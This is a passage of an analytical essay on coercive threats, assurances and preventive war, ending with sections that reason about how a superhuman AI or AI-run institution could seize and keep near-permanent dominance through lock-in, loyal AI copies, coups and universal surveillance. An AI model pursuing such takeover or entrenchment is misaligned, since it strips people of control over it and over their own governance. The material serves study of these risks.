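Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. But Sechser acknowledges that the comparison does not control for other differences between the cases. Strong states may demand more, as his bargaining model predicts, or challenge more stubborn opponents. The figures are consistent with these explanations as well as with the argument about assurances.

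*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), also by Sechser, provides more direct evidence. Across more than 200 coercive threats, challengers succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make further demands. According to Cebul and colleagues, Sechser also found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was close by, had attacked them before or could send its forces far afield. These features should make a threat more believable and so encourage compliance. The targets' resistance suggests that they worried about future demands, although Sechser accepts that his data can't prove it.

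The same pattern appears in economic disputes. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) found that governments facing sanctions concede less to a state with which they expect frequent conflict. Such a state is also more willing to impose sanctions, so it tends to use them when they gain it little.

### Force that costs too little

In *Cheap Threats* (2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain offers a different explanation for why strong states' threats fail. She argues that the United States has reduced the sacrifice involved in using force so much that threatening it no longer shows determination. The country now relies on volunteers, contractors, drones and precision air strikes, shares the work with allies and pays for its wars by borrowing. Opponents learn very little from a threat like this, because it lacks the expense or risk that would stop a less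 determined government from making it.

Chamberlain reports that American compellent threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, objects that these rates come from only 19 cases, eleven during the Cold War and eight after it. A difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in five.

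He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. Historians have no evidence that the Chinese received the nuclear threat that Chamberlain credits with ending the Korean War in 1953. In 1970, breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks that Chamberlain thinks American ships in the Mediterranean turned back. The United States had sent the ships mainly to deter the Soviet Union. The agreement that North Vietnam signed after the American bombing of December 1972 was nearly identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. If these cases count as failures, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 per cent and the difference between the periods almost disappears.

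Chamberlain's reasoning also conflicts with the two-move game described earlier, in which a rival believed the threat because the dominant power would lose little by punishing. Sechser asks why anyone would doubt that a state will use force when it would lose little by doing so. Chamberlain answers that opponents expect the first air strikes but not a long war. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya thought the Americans might drop a few bombs and go home.

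Sechser replies that force then demands too much of the United States rather than too little. Air strikes demand little, but defeating a stubborn government may require ground troops for years, and American leaders have made clear that they want to avoid this. During the Libyan war of 2011, President Barack Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops, so his opponents could see quite accurately how far he would go.

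Sechser has the stronger argument. A state can lose little by punishing mildly and still fail to deter a ruler who can survive mild punishment. The loss that matters is the one the state would suffer by inflicting enough harm to change the ruler's mind. If that loss were also small, nothing in Chamberlain's cases suggests that opponents would doubt the threat, though they might still doubt the assurance.

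### Demands that threaten survival

In his doctoral thesis, *On Death Ground* (2010), Phil Haun studied 116 conflicts between 1918 and 2003 in which a great power could threaten a weaker state's survival but not vice versa. He found that coercion succeeded in just over half of them, well above the 36 per cent in Sechser's data for states that outspent their targets. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because Haun counts limited uses of force as coercion along with threats, while Sechser counts only full compliance as success.

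Haun blames most failures on the size of the demand. Because a great power would probably win a war, it can demand a lot, including territory or a change of government. A weak state will not agree to its own destruction, and a ruler may refuse even a smaller demand if giving in would encourage rivals at home to overthrow him.

Haun gives less weight to the fear of later demands. He argues that great powers have mostly overcome it by acting in coalitions, bringing other great powers into the negotiations, or exchanging concessions in small steps. But a power that uses these methods accepts partners who can restrain it and gives things up, which makes concessions more burdensome even when it avoids a war.

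Haun's detailed cases are the American conflicts with Iraq, Serbia and Libya. In 1990 the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, and Haun thinks Washington was counting on Iraq to refuse, which would justify a war. Before invading in 2003, the United States told Iraq to give up its forbidden weapons or face regime change. According to Haun, Saddam chose to comply with the United Nations resolution, and the United States invaded anyway. Iraqi officials had long suspected that nothing they did would be enough. Cebul and colleagues quote the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to weapons inspectors after the first Gulf War that Iraq had no "guarantee that you will not attack us again".

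The 1999 bombing of Serbia over Kosovo was more limited. Haun counts it among the campaigns in which the United States accepted smaller gains than an invasion might have brought, to avoid the cost of invasion and occupation.

Libya shows how an assurance can work and how a great power can later undermine it. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not push for regime change. In 2011 the United States joined a military campaign against him, and he was overthrown and killed. American officials could argue that the uprising had changed the situation, but another ruler deciding whether to disarm may care only about what happened to Gaddafi.

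If Haun is right, a dominant power can avoid many failures by asking for less, which is easier if it wants only to keep its position than if it wants to remake other governments. The difficulty returns if staying dominant requires weaker states to disarm or admit inspectors, because they would be giving up the means to resist the next demand.

### What failed demands leave out

The fact that demands often fail is weak evidence that dominance is costly to maintain, because most of the cases above concern compellence, while a power that is already dominant mainly has to deter challengers. Compellence is probably harder because it needs a deadline and a stopping point, because giving something up in public is humiliating, and because people tend to resist a loss more strongly than they pursue an equal gain.

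In two earlier studies that Sechser cites, threats to protect an ally succeeded 59 and 50 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for compellent threats in his own data. He treats this comparison as tentative because the threats arose in different circumstances. The deterrence figures also come only from crises, in which someone had already challenged the threat or seemed about to. They leave out threats of retaliation so well understood that nobody considered an attack.

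A strong power's threats can fail more often than a weaker power's even when more states do what it wants. Suppose a strong power wants 100 weaker states to give up a weapon. Ninety do so before it says anything, because they can guess what would follow. It then threatens the other ten, and three give in. Its threats have succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, although 93 of the 100 states have done what it wanted. A weaker power, which nobody obeys in advance, might threaten only the ten easiest targets and persuade six. Its success rate would be 60 per cent, but only six states would have obeyed it.

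In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser make the same point about strength in nuclear crises that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo made about reputation. States that are easily frightened stay out of crises or give way early, and those that remain tend to be well matched, so strength no longer predicts who will win. Strength should matter more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan in 1945. Downes and Glaser find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, too few to test the idea properly, and 30 per cent of them succeeded.

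Selection effects don't prove that dominance has few drawbacks, either. When nobody attacks, a threat may have deterred everyone, or perhaps nobody wanted to attack. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein objected that an early study of deterrence counted successes where there had been little sign of an intended attack. The survey experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose which respondents faced a stronger China. It still found that strength makes assurances harder to believe.

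Assurances can fail in deterrence too. In the autumn of 1950, the United States tried to keep China out of the Korean War by assuring Beijing that it did not threaten Chinese territory. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, whose research Cebul and colleagues cite, Mao Zedong stopped believing these assurances when American troops crossed into North Korea. He concluded that war with the United States was inevitable and sent his army into Korea.

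## Shifting power can cause war even when threats are believed

War can also break out between two states that know each other's strength and believe each other's threats when one of them is quickly growing stronger. A dominant power has more to lose than anyone else from a rival's rise, so it may fight even if nobody defies it.

### Why states fight when both could do better

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why rational states ever fight. War harms both sides, so two states would do better to agree in advance to divide what they are fighting over the way the war probably would.

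Suppose a dominant power and a rival dispute territory worth 100. The dominant power has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. Fighting is worth 64 to the dominant power (80 per cent of the remaining 80) and 16 to the rival. Both would rather accept any division that gives the dominant power between 64 and 84 than fight. The width of this range, 20, is the bargaining surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting. A stronger dominant power can demand a larger share, but the range stays just as wide. If its chance of winning were 95 per cent, both sides would prefer any division that gave it between 76 and 96.

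Fearon objects that the usual explanations of war don't account for the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Writers on international politics often say that states fight because no world government stops them, or because a leader expects to gain more than he loses. These reasons may explain why a leader finds war attractive, but not why the two sides fail to agree on one of these deals.

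Fearon accepts two main explanations for war. One is that states have private information about their armies and their determination, and reasons to bluff about both, so an opponent may offer too little. Sechser's account of why strong states demand too much is an explanation of this kind. The other is the commitment problem, which also makes a strong state's promises of restraint hard to believe. Fearon finds a third explanation less convincing, that states fight over prizes nobody can divide, such as a throne. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that two states could always draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. If they fight instead, they do so because the loser of the draw wouldn't accept the result.

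Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Combatants learn about each other as they fight, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. He also points to Britain in the 1930s, when leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to try to satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, they became more confident that they understood his aims and less willing to make a deal.

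### The most a rising state can credibly offer

People have long argued that a declining power should fight while it can still win. Fearon considers this argument incomplete, because the rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak and so has good reason to offer the declining state concessions. Powell worked out when the rising state can't offer enough to prevent war.

Suppose a dominant power and a rival share benefits worth 1 every year, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. Either can start a war. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share *d* of them. The rival's chance of winning is *w* if war starts this year and *w* + *D* if it starts in any later year. Both sides value a benefit next year at *v* times the same benefit now. If *v* is 0.95, all present and future benefits are worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 today.

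Suppose the rival's chance of winning is about to jump from 20 to 60 per cent, and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, leaving 16 out of 20. If the dominant power fights now, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting those 16, which is worth 12.8 on average. The rival has to offer at least that much to prevent the war.

This year the rival can hand over everything, which is worth 1. For later years, it can credibly promise only what it would still be willing to give once it is stronger. It would then have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and could get 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year by fighting, so it would not accept less. That leaves the dominant power at most 0.52 a year, worth 0.95 × 20 × 0.52 = 9.9 today. The rival's best credible offer is therefore worth about 10.9, which is too little to prevent the dominant power from attacking.

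Both sides would have preferred a deal. War is worth only 3.2 to the rival, so the rival would promise the dominant power 14 and keep 6. But to honor that promise, it would have to accept less in later years than it could then get by fighting, and both sides know it would refuse. The dominant power has reason to fight now even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because it dislikes the terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival.

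If the rival's chance of winning were going to rise only to 40 per cent, the rival could get 0.32 a year by fighting. It could then credibly offer the dominant power 13.9, and the dominant power would accept a deal.

The general condition follows in a few steps. Let *B* be the value of all present and future benefits, *P* what the dominant power can expect from fighting now, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ what the rival can expect from fighting this year and next year. The most the rival can offer is this year's 1 plus *v*(*B* − *R*₂). Since 1 + *vB* equals *B*, the offer comes to *B* − *vR*₂. War follows if *P* is larger than this, which is the same as

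*vR*₂ − *R*₁ > *B* − (*P* + *R*₁).

The left side measures how much the rival's power grows from one year to the next, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. In the example, the jump to 60 per cent produces a shift of 5.9, which exceeds the surplus of 4. The smaller rise to 40 per cent produces a shift of only 2.9, which is too small to cause war.

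Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, earlier found the same condition behind conflicts within states. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite can overthrow an elected government only during a severe downturn. The poor majority would like to buy the elite off with several years of low taxes. But the danger of a coup will probably pass when the economy recovers, and the majority will then raise taxes again, so the elite seizes power while it can.

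For states so patient that they care almost as much about next year as about this one, the condition becomes much simpler. As a share of all benefits, the shift is *D*(1 − *d*) and the surplus is *d*, so war follows if

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to cause a war. If war would destroy only 2 per cent, a rise of just over 2 points is enough.

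| Share of benefits that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that causes war |
|---|---|
| 2% | More than 2 points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

Patience makes war more likely in this model, whereas in the chain-store models it helped a dominant power keep the peace. In the example with the jump to 60 per cent, the dominant power attacks only if *v* is above 0.75. A less patient power would take everything this year and accept worse terms afterwards.

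Dustin Tingley tested this prediction in the laboratory in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Participants playing for money divided a resource over repeated rounds while their bargaining strength changed. When Tingley made further rounds more likely, giving participants more reason to care about the future, they reached wasteful outcomes more often. This supports the mechanism, although governments deciding on war have far more at stake than people dividing small sums.

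### Cheap victories and early strikes

Powell's formula implies, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself, that a large lead doesn't remove a dominant power's temptation to attack if a rival can close much of that lead before the two sides next negotiate. The version for patient states doesn't include the present balance of power, so a power whose chance of victory is about to fall from 95 to 65 per cent has the same reason to attack as one whose chance is about to fall from 60 to 30.

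The formula also suggests that a dominant power that makes its wars less destructive may have less defiance to punish but more rising states to fight. If it could win a war while destroying only 2 per cent of the benefits, its threats would be very credible, like those of the power in the two-move game that lost little by punishing. But it would also have a reason to attack any rival whose chance of winning was about to rise by 3 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the benefits, rivals might doubt its threats, but it would have no reason to attack a rising state.

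This applies only to a war that ends the rival's rise, which a few air strikes may not do. The problem also doesn't arise when a power makes its threats more believable without making war less destructive, for example by cutting off its own retreat or building a reputation for punishing.

Economic growth alone rarely makes a state stronger fast enough to meet the condition. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s, whose economies were growing quickly relative to the American one. Neither built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never considered them security threats. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, but building nuclear weapons could have made it safe from an American invasion for the first time. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed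 Iranian nuclear sites, although Iran denied that it wanted a bomb. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and warns that a state close to building a superintelligent system could be attacked.

Power can shift in an instant if striking first brings a large advantage. A state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and Powell shows that this has the same effect as a rise in the opponent's strength. The thresholds in the table still apply, but *D* is now the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if its opponent does. If a state has a 65 per cent chance of winning when it strikes first and a 35 per cent chance when its opponent does, *D* is 30 points, which is enough to cause war when war destroys a fifth of the benefits.

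Power may also shift inside the dominant state. In another of Powell's models, a governing party decides whether to fight, and victory improves its chance of staying in office. Suppose whichever party is in office takes 80 per cent of the state's benefits and the other gets 20. The governing party has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office under peace and a 60 per cent chance if it wins a war. If the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the party will accept peace if its country gets at least 54 per cent of the benefits. The foreign rival would concede up to 68 per cent, so the two sides can agree.

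If the state instead has a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 5 per cent, the governing party prefers war even if the rival offers everything, because agreeing would mean giving up the improvement in its chance of staying in office. The opposition could prevent the war by promising to share more of the benefits if it took over, but nobody would believe it. The same 10-point political advantage leads to war only in the stronger state, because that state would probably win and would lose little by fighting.

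### When deterring costs more than fighting

Powell's second mechanism can lead to war even when power does not shift between the two states. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but omit the cost of the forces that prevent it. When Powell includes both, a state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. Slantchev calls the expense of deterrence the "costs of peace" and treats it as a cause of war in its own right.

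Let *m* be the share of their joint resources that two states spend each year on the forces that keep each other from attacking. Let *A* be the advantage of attacking, which is the difference between a state's chance of winning if it builds up for war and attacks and its chance if the other state does so. For very patient states, at least one prefers war if

*d* < *m* + (1 − *d*)*A*.

The comparison is simplest when attacking brings no advantage (*A* = 0). War then destroys a share *d* of the two states' joint resources in every later year, while an armed peace uses a share *m*. If the states spend 10 per cent of these resources on arms, at least one of them gains from a war that would destroy less than 10 per cent. If the attacker also has a 20-percentage-point better chance of winning, war becomes attractive even if it would destroy almost 25 per cent.

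Both states would be better off if they spent less on arms and stayed at peace, but a state that disarms can't trust the other not to attack. The inequality doesn't identify which state will attack. It may well be the weaker one, because matching a richer opponent takes a larger share of its income.

This is a direct objection to the claim that a dominant power can hold its position cheaply if rivals believe its threats. In Powell's model, the threats deter both states from attacking as long as both keep paying for their forces, but the expense of those forces is the reason for war.

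President Dwight Eisenhower considered this problem in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. As Powell notes, Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work. It would require the United States to stay ready at every moment to inflict greater losses than it would suffer, and he feared that the expense, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the country either to war or into some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

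Eisenhower did not start that war. In October 1953 his administration adopted a policy meant to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. It relied more heavily on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large armies. A power that finds deterrence too expensive can therefore look for a cheaper way to deter before it considers attacking. The letter shows that a president took the argument seriously, but not how often such calculations end in war.

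The argument is also weaker for a power that faces many rivals. In Powell's model, the winner has no other enemies and can stop buying arms. Rome could not have disarmed after destroying one client state, because it needed the same legions to intimidate the others. The United States in 1953 was closer to Powell's case, since it kept its forces largely because of one opponent.

The argument would also be weaker if credibility let a dominant power keep a smaller army, because *m* would fall and reduce the temptation to fight.

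### Bargaining away future power

A dominant power with fully credible threats seems able to avoid a preventive war easily by ordering the rising state to stop rising. In the first example, the war happened because the rival's chance of winning would jump to 60 per cent. If the rival scrapped enough weapons to keep that chance at 40 per cent, it could concede enough to satisfy the dominant power and still keep benefits worth about 7, more than twice what it would expect from the war.

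Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, develops this idea into a general objection to Powell. Earlier models let states bargain only over benefits such as territory. Chadefaux also lets them bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war, and assumes that a state can give these up without losing any benefits. In this model, states never fight, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. A rival's promise to behave well later is not credible by itself, but giving up its weapons first makes the promise hard to break.

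Chadefaux finds many examples of states that limited their own power in this way. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking Britain. After the First World War, the United States began building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's, and some officials in London refused to rule out a future war with America. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential to war, under a common authority. Germany's economy could then grow without alarming France.

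States may also hold back without negotiating because they expect a hostile reaction, so Chadefaux thinks historians see only some cases of restraint. But agreements to hold back may not last. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, and seven years later it attacked the United States.

A rising state may also be unable to give up the right amount of power. It can scrap ten of its thirty battleships, but it can't build half of its first nuclear weapon. Chadefaux points out that if it gives up too little, the other state still attacks, and if it gives up too much, it has to rely on the other state's promises instead. The second danger is especially serious when the other state is a dominant power, as it was for Gaddafi. The dominant power also has to be able to check that its rival isn't arming in secret.

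Another difficulty is that the same things often provide both benefits and power. China could accept a limit on its missiles more easily than a limit on its economic growth, which brings wealth as well as power. Fearon showed in 1996 that two states can avoid war even when they bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger, because the stronger side takes slices too small to be worth fighting over. Powell adds that this can fail if one slice, such as a mountain pass, suddenly changes the military balance.

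Chadefaux shows that bargaining can also fail if the two states value the future differently. A rising state that cares much less about the future than the declining one won't give up enough now to reassure its rival. He tentatively suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy might be the most dangerous combination, assuming that autocrats look further ahead than elected leaders, but he admits that a government's patience is hard to measure.

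A state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against its other neighbours, so it may prefer to fight. A single dominant power could ease this problem by protecting a state that disarms, but the state would then have to trust its protector. Domestic politics can also make such concessions difficult. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a second naval treaty, which many in the army and on the right considered treason, and he became the target of an assassination attempt.

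Chadefaux's result implies that a dominant power may avoid war if its rivals can visibly and safely limit their strength. But the power has to keep negotiating and checking those limits, which adds to the ongoing cost of staying dominant.

### Slow shifts and the historical record

*Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) concludes that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. It examines shifts that continue over any number of periods, whereas Powell's formula compares one year with the next and so seems to suggest that a dominant power has little reason to attack a slowly rising rival.

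Suppose that, in the first example, the rival's chance of winning rises from 20 to 60 per cent in five yearly steps of 8 points, each far too small to cause a war alone. After five years, the rival could get benefits worth 9.6 by fighting. That is worth 7.4 today, so the dominant power can expect at most 12.6 of the total 20 from peace, even if the rival hands over everything in the meantime. Fighting now is worth 12.8 to the dominant power, so it attacks. If the same rise took ten years, peace could be worth as much as 14.3, and a deal would be possible.

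So the further ahead the dominant power looks, the slower a rival's rise must be to seem safe. A government that thinks only about the next election may ignore a rise that a government planning decades ahead would want to stop. For a state that hopes to stay dominant indefinitely, the total shift in power matters more than its speed.

It is hard to say how often such calculations have caused wars. According to Chadefaux, the historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Historians still dispute this for the First World War, although one influential school holds that Germany wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. Leaders have certainly thought this way. In November 1937 Hitler told a meeting that Germany's relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945 and that he was determined to act by then. However, he wanted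 to conquer territory rather than protect an existing position.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that the theory is hard to test statistically because it concerns what leaders expect to happen to their power, while the usual data record only the power states actually had. A war may also prevent the expected shift that caused it, so the shift never appears in the data.

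Powell himself became cautious, and in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* he calls the importance of shifting power as a cause of conflict "an open question". He observes that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus is very large, and that a state falling behind can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse. He concedes that this has limited relevance to weakly governed countries, where no rule turns a few extra votes into control of the state.

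The theory also has trouble explaining how wars end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, point out that if a state fights because it can't trust its rival's promises, it should keep fighting until the rival can no longer threaten it. Yet 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. In their model, even large and rapid shifts in power don't always cause war. Deterrence fails when a state expects its victim to make peace soon after a surprise attack, because a short war uses up fewer resources. As the fighting uses up resources, both sides have less to gain by continuing, which can eventually make a settlement possible.

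A dominant power is more likely than most states to win completely, but it may not think complete victory is worth the effort. In 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. For the next twelve years the United States flew patrols over Iraq and supported sanctions and weapons inspections, before invading in 2003.

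## The case that a superhuman AI's dominance would nearly enforce itself

Three American presidents dealt with Iraq between the 1991 ceasefire and the 2003 invasion, and Saddam Hussein could hope that one of them would tire of the patrols and inspections. Some writers on AI describe an AI ruler that would give its rivals no such hope. It would never die or change its mind, its officials would all want what it wants, and it could defeat any challenger with almost no loss to itself.

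These writers argue that an AI, or an institution run by AI systems, could keep its position for a very long time. Their work also suggests that its threats would be so credible that it would seldom have to punish anyone, but this is mostly an inference. Bostrom comes close to saying it directly.

### Bostrom's nearly invisible ruler

Bostrom expects that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on. The resulting singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. If the singleton were a superintelligent machine, its subjects might hardly notice it in daily life, because it could enforce only a few background conditions that guarantee security.

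Bostrom also imagines a singleton without a ruler. People could adopt a moral code of favouring others who follow it, and once enough did, the rest would join out of self-interest. In the condition for compliance, (*p* − *q*)*h* + *k* > *g*, such a code works mainly through *k*, the benefits that a defector forfeits, so it needs little punishment. But somebody still has to find out who is following the code, and Bostrom says the idea depends on whether monitoring and enforcement are feasible. He adds that better cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to form, and that some singletons would waste a lot on extra layers of bureaucracy.

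A state with a decisive lead may also decline to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine account of Bostrom's argument, recalls the American plan for international control of atomic energy, which collapsed when Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote him. Bostrom thinks many of the things that hold people back would not apply to an AI. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI might value every unit of resources equally, and would then take the bet if the odds were slightly better than even. Rivals would have more reason to believe such an AI when it threatened something dangerous to itself, but they could be less sure that it would leave them alone.

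Superhuman intelligence may matter less than the absence of opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he thinks an agent with human intelligence could take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful, internally coordinated and unopposed.

### From stored values to an institution that lasts

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) also assumes only human-level ability. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and argues that an institution built from such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years.

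The institution first has to preserve its original purpose. An AI could store a whole mind that has studied the founders' intentions and can rule on cases they never foresaw, whereas written laws leave gaps that later judges fill in their own way. Keeping several copies of that mind protects it from small errors. If each stored copy of a binary digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in different places also protects the mind if an earthquake destroys one of the computers.

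It also has to carry out those intentions faithfully. This is harder because AI systems that act in the world have to keep learning, and learning could change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting the systems often to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and compare their answers. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the American constitution means. If the institution still feared that the systems' goals might change, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress altogether.

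Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. It could spread copies of everything it needs across the Earth and use energy sources that work without sunlight, so even a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption would not destroy it. It could also build loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else and use them to watch anyone who might become a threat.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about memory and survival solid but are less sure about faithful execution. Faithful execution requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They think this problem would be easier for a dominant institution, because it could ban competing systems and take as long as it needed to test its own.

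They claim that such an institution is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to build one. They also assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers have agreed to create it and given it the means to defend itself. The argument therefore can't show how a ruler would reach that position, or whether rivals would fight to prevent it.

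### Why rivals would believe its threats

In the two-move game, the dominant power would punish whenever it lost less by doing so than the 3 it won back. An AI that lost only 0.1 by punishing would do it even to win back 0.2, so its threats would be believable even against salami tactics. The AI would then lose less overall from punishing rivals, because fewer would defy it and each punishment would hurt it less.

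This point is an inference, though it draws on Finnveden and colleagues' picture of an institution that only worldwide destruction could end. It assumes that rivals can't do serious harm in return, and that the AI can easily inflict enough harm to change a determined ruler's mind, which Sechser thought American air power failed to do. The spare copies and machines that make victory easy are forces that the AI has to build and maintain beforehand.

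Exactly preserved goals would also help the AI deter rivals, because a fixed goal of punishing defiance would really commit it to fighting, whereas the ordinary firm in the chain-store models only pretends to be committed. Rivals could not wait for a milder successor or test a new leader, so the AI would again need to punish less often. This depends on builders being able to instil exactly this goal, including the willingness to punish when doing so brings more harm than benefit to the AI, and on rivals knowing that they have done so. But such an AI would also take a long view, and in Powell's model a patient power has more reason to attack a rising rival.

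An AI might also be able to explain its threats to every rival, a possibility that none of these writers discusses. In Schelling's small model, a one-in-ten chance of failure made a commitment to certain punishment worth −0.3. Suppose an AI could speak to each rival in its own language, answer questions and check that it had understood. If this lowered the chance of failure to one in a hundred, the commitment would be worth

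0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 12 = 0.87.

A threat becomes worth making once its chance of failure drops below one in thirteen. By explaining the threat clearly, the AI would avoid having to punish rivals that would otherwise have misunderstood it. This assumes that most failures are misunderstandings. A clear explanation can't help with a rival that has already committed itself, or with one that understands the threat but doubts the assurance.

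### Ruling without generals or heirs

Human rulers must guard against their own followers as well as foreign rivals. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains a military coup as an attempt to create a shared belief about who will win. Soldiers may join plotters they dislike because they expect everyone else to join, so a human ruler's threats are only as reliable as the officers who would carry them out.

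Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that leaders could seize power without human supporters by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Such systems would also help a ruler already in power. It would make fewer concessions, because it would not have to buy off generals, and it would need fewer forces and less monitoring, because it would not need guards and informers to protect it from them. This depends on the systems really being loyal, and on nobody having secretly built in loyalty to someone else, a danger the same paper raises.

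Immortality may matter less. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before old age kills them, but the deaths of Stalin and Mao changed a great deal. A ruler that can't die doesn't have to manage a succession, but it may still face a coup.

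Copies could remove that danger as well. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI to imitate him, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this might not work with human minds, because people's goals are partly about themselves. Each Stalin might pursue his own happiness and come into conflict with the others. AI systems designed to share one impersonal goal would be less likely to do so. Rivals also couldn't look for a timid local commander to test, because every copy would respond in the same way.

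Copies also share weaknesses, so an attack that corrupts one may corrupt them all. Spare copies protect only against failures that happen independently. Finnveden and colleagues say that, among outside threats, they are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one.

### Detecting challenges early

To show that an institution could watch everyone, Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case in which each person has a loyal AI constantly observing them. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. They report that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. The table applies those rates to a population of eight billion.

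| Price of computation | One observer for a year | Eight billion observers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2022 | $88,000 | $700 trillion |
| After a sixfold fall | $14,600 | $117 trillion |
| After a 300-fold fall | $290 | $2.3 trillion |

At 2022 prices, the computing alone would have cost about seven times what the world economy produced that year. After a decade of slowly falling prices it would still cost more than the world's 2022 output, but if prices fell quickly it would cost about as much as governments spent on their armed forces in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to make prices fall faster and society much richer. They also suspect that far less surveillance would be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a comparable rival or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

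MacAskill adds that advanced AI would predict events much better, so rulers using it would make fewer mistakes. Better detection would raise *p* and fewer false alarms would lower *q*, but the savings would mostly be in monitoring. Those savings depend on the observers being at least as capable as those they observe. Finnveden and colleagues concede that a loyal AI might not understand what a more capable, disloyal one was doing, and that the institution might have to ban all AI more capable than the loyal one. Enforcing that ban would also require monitoring.

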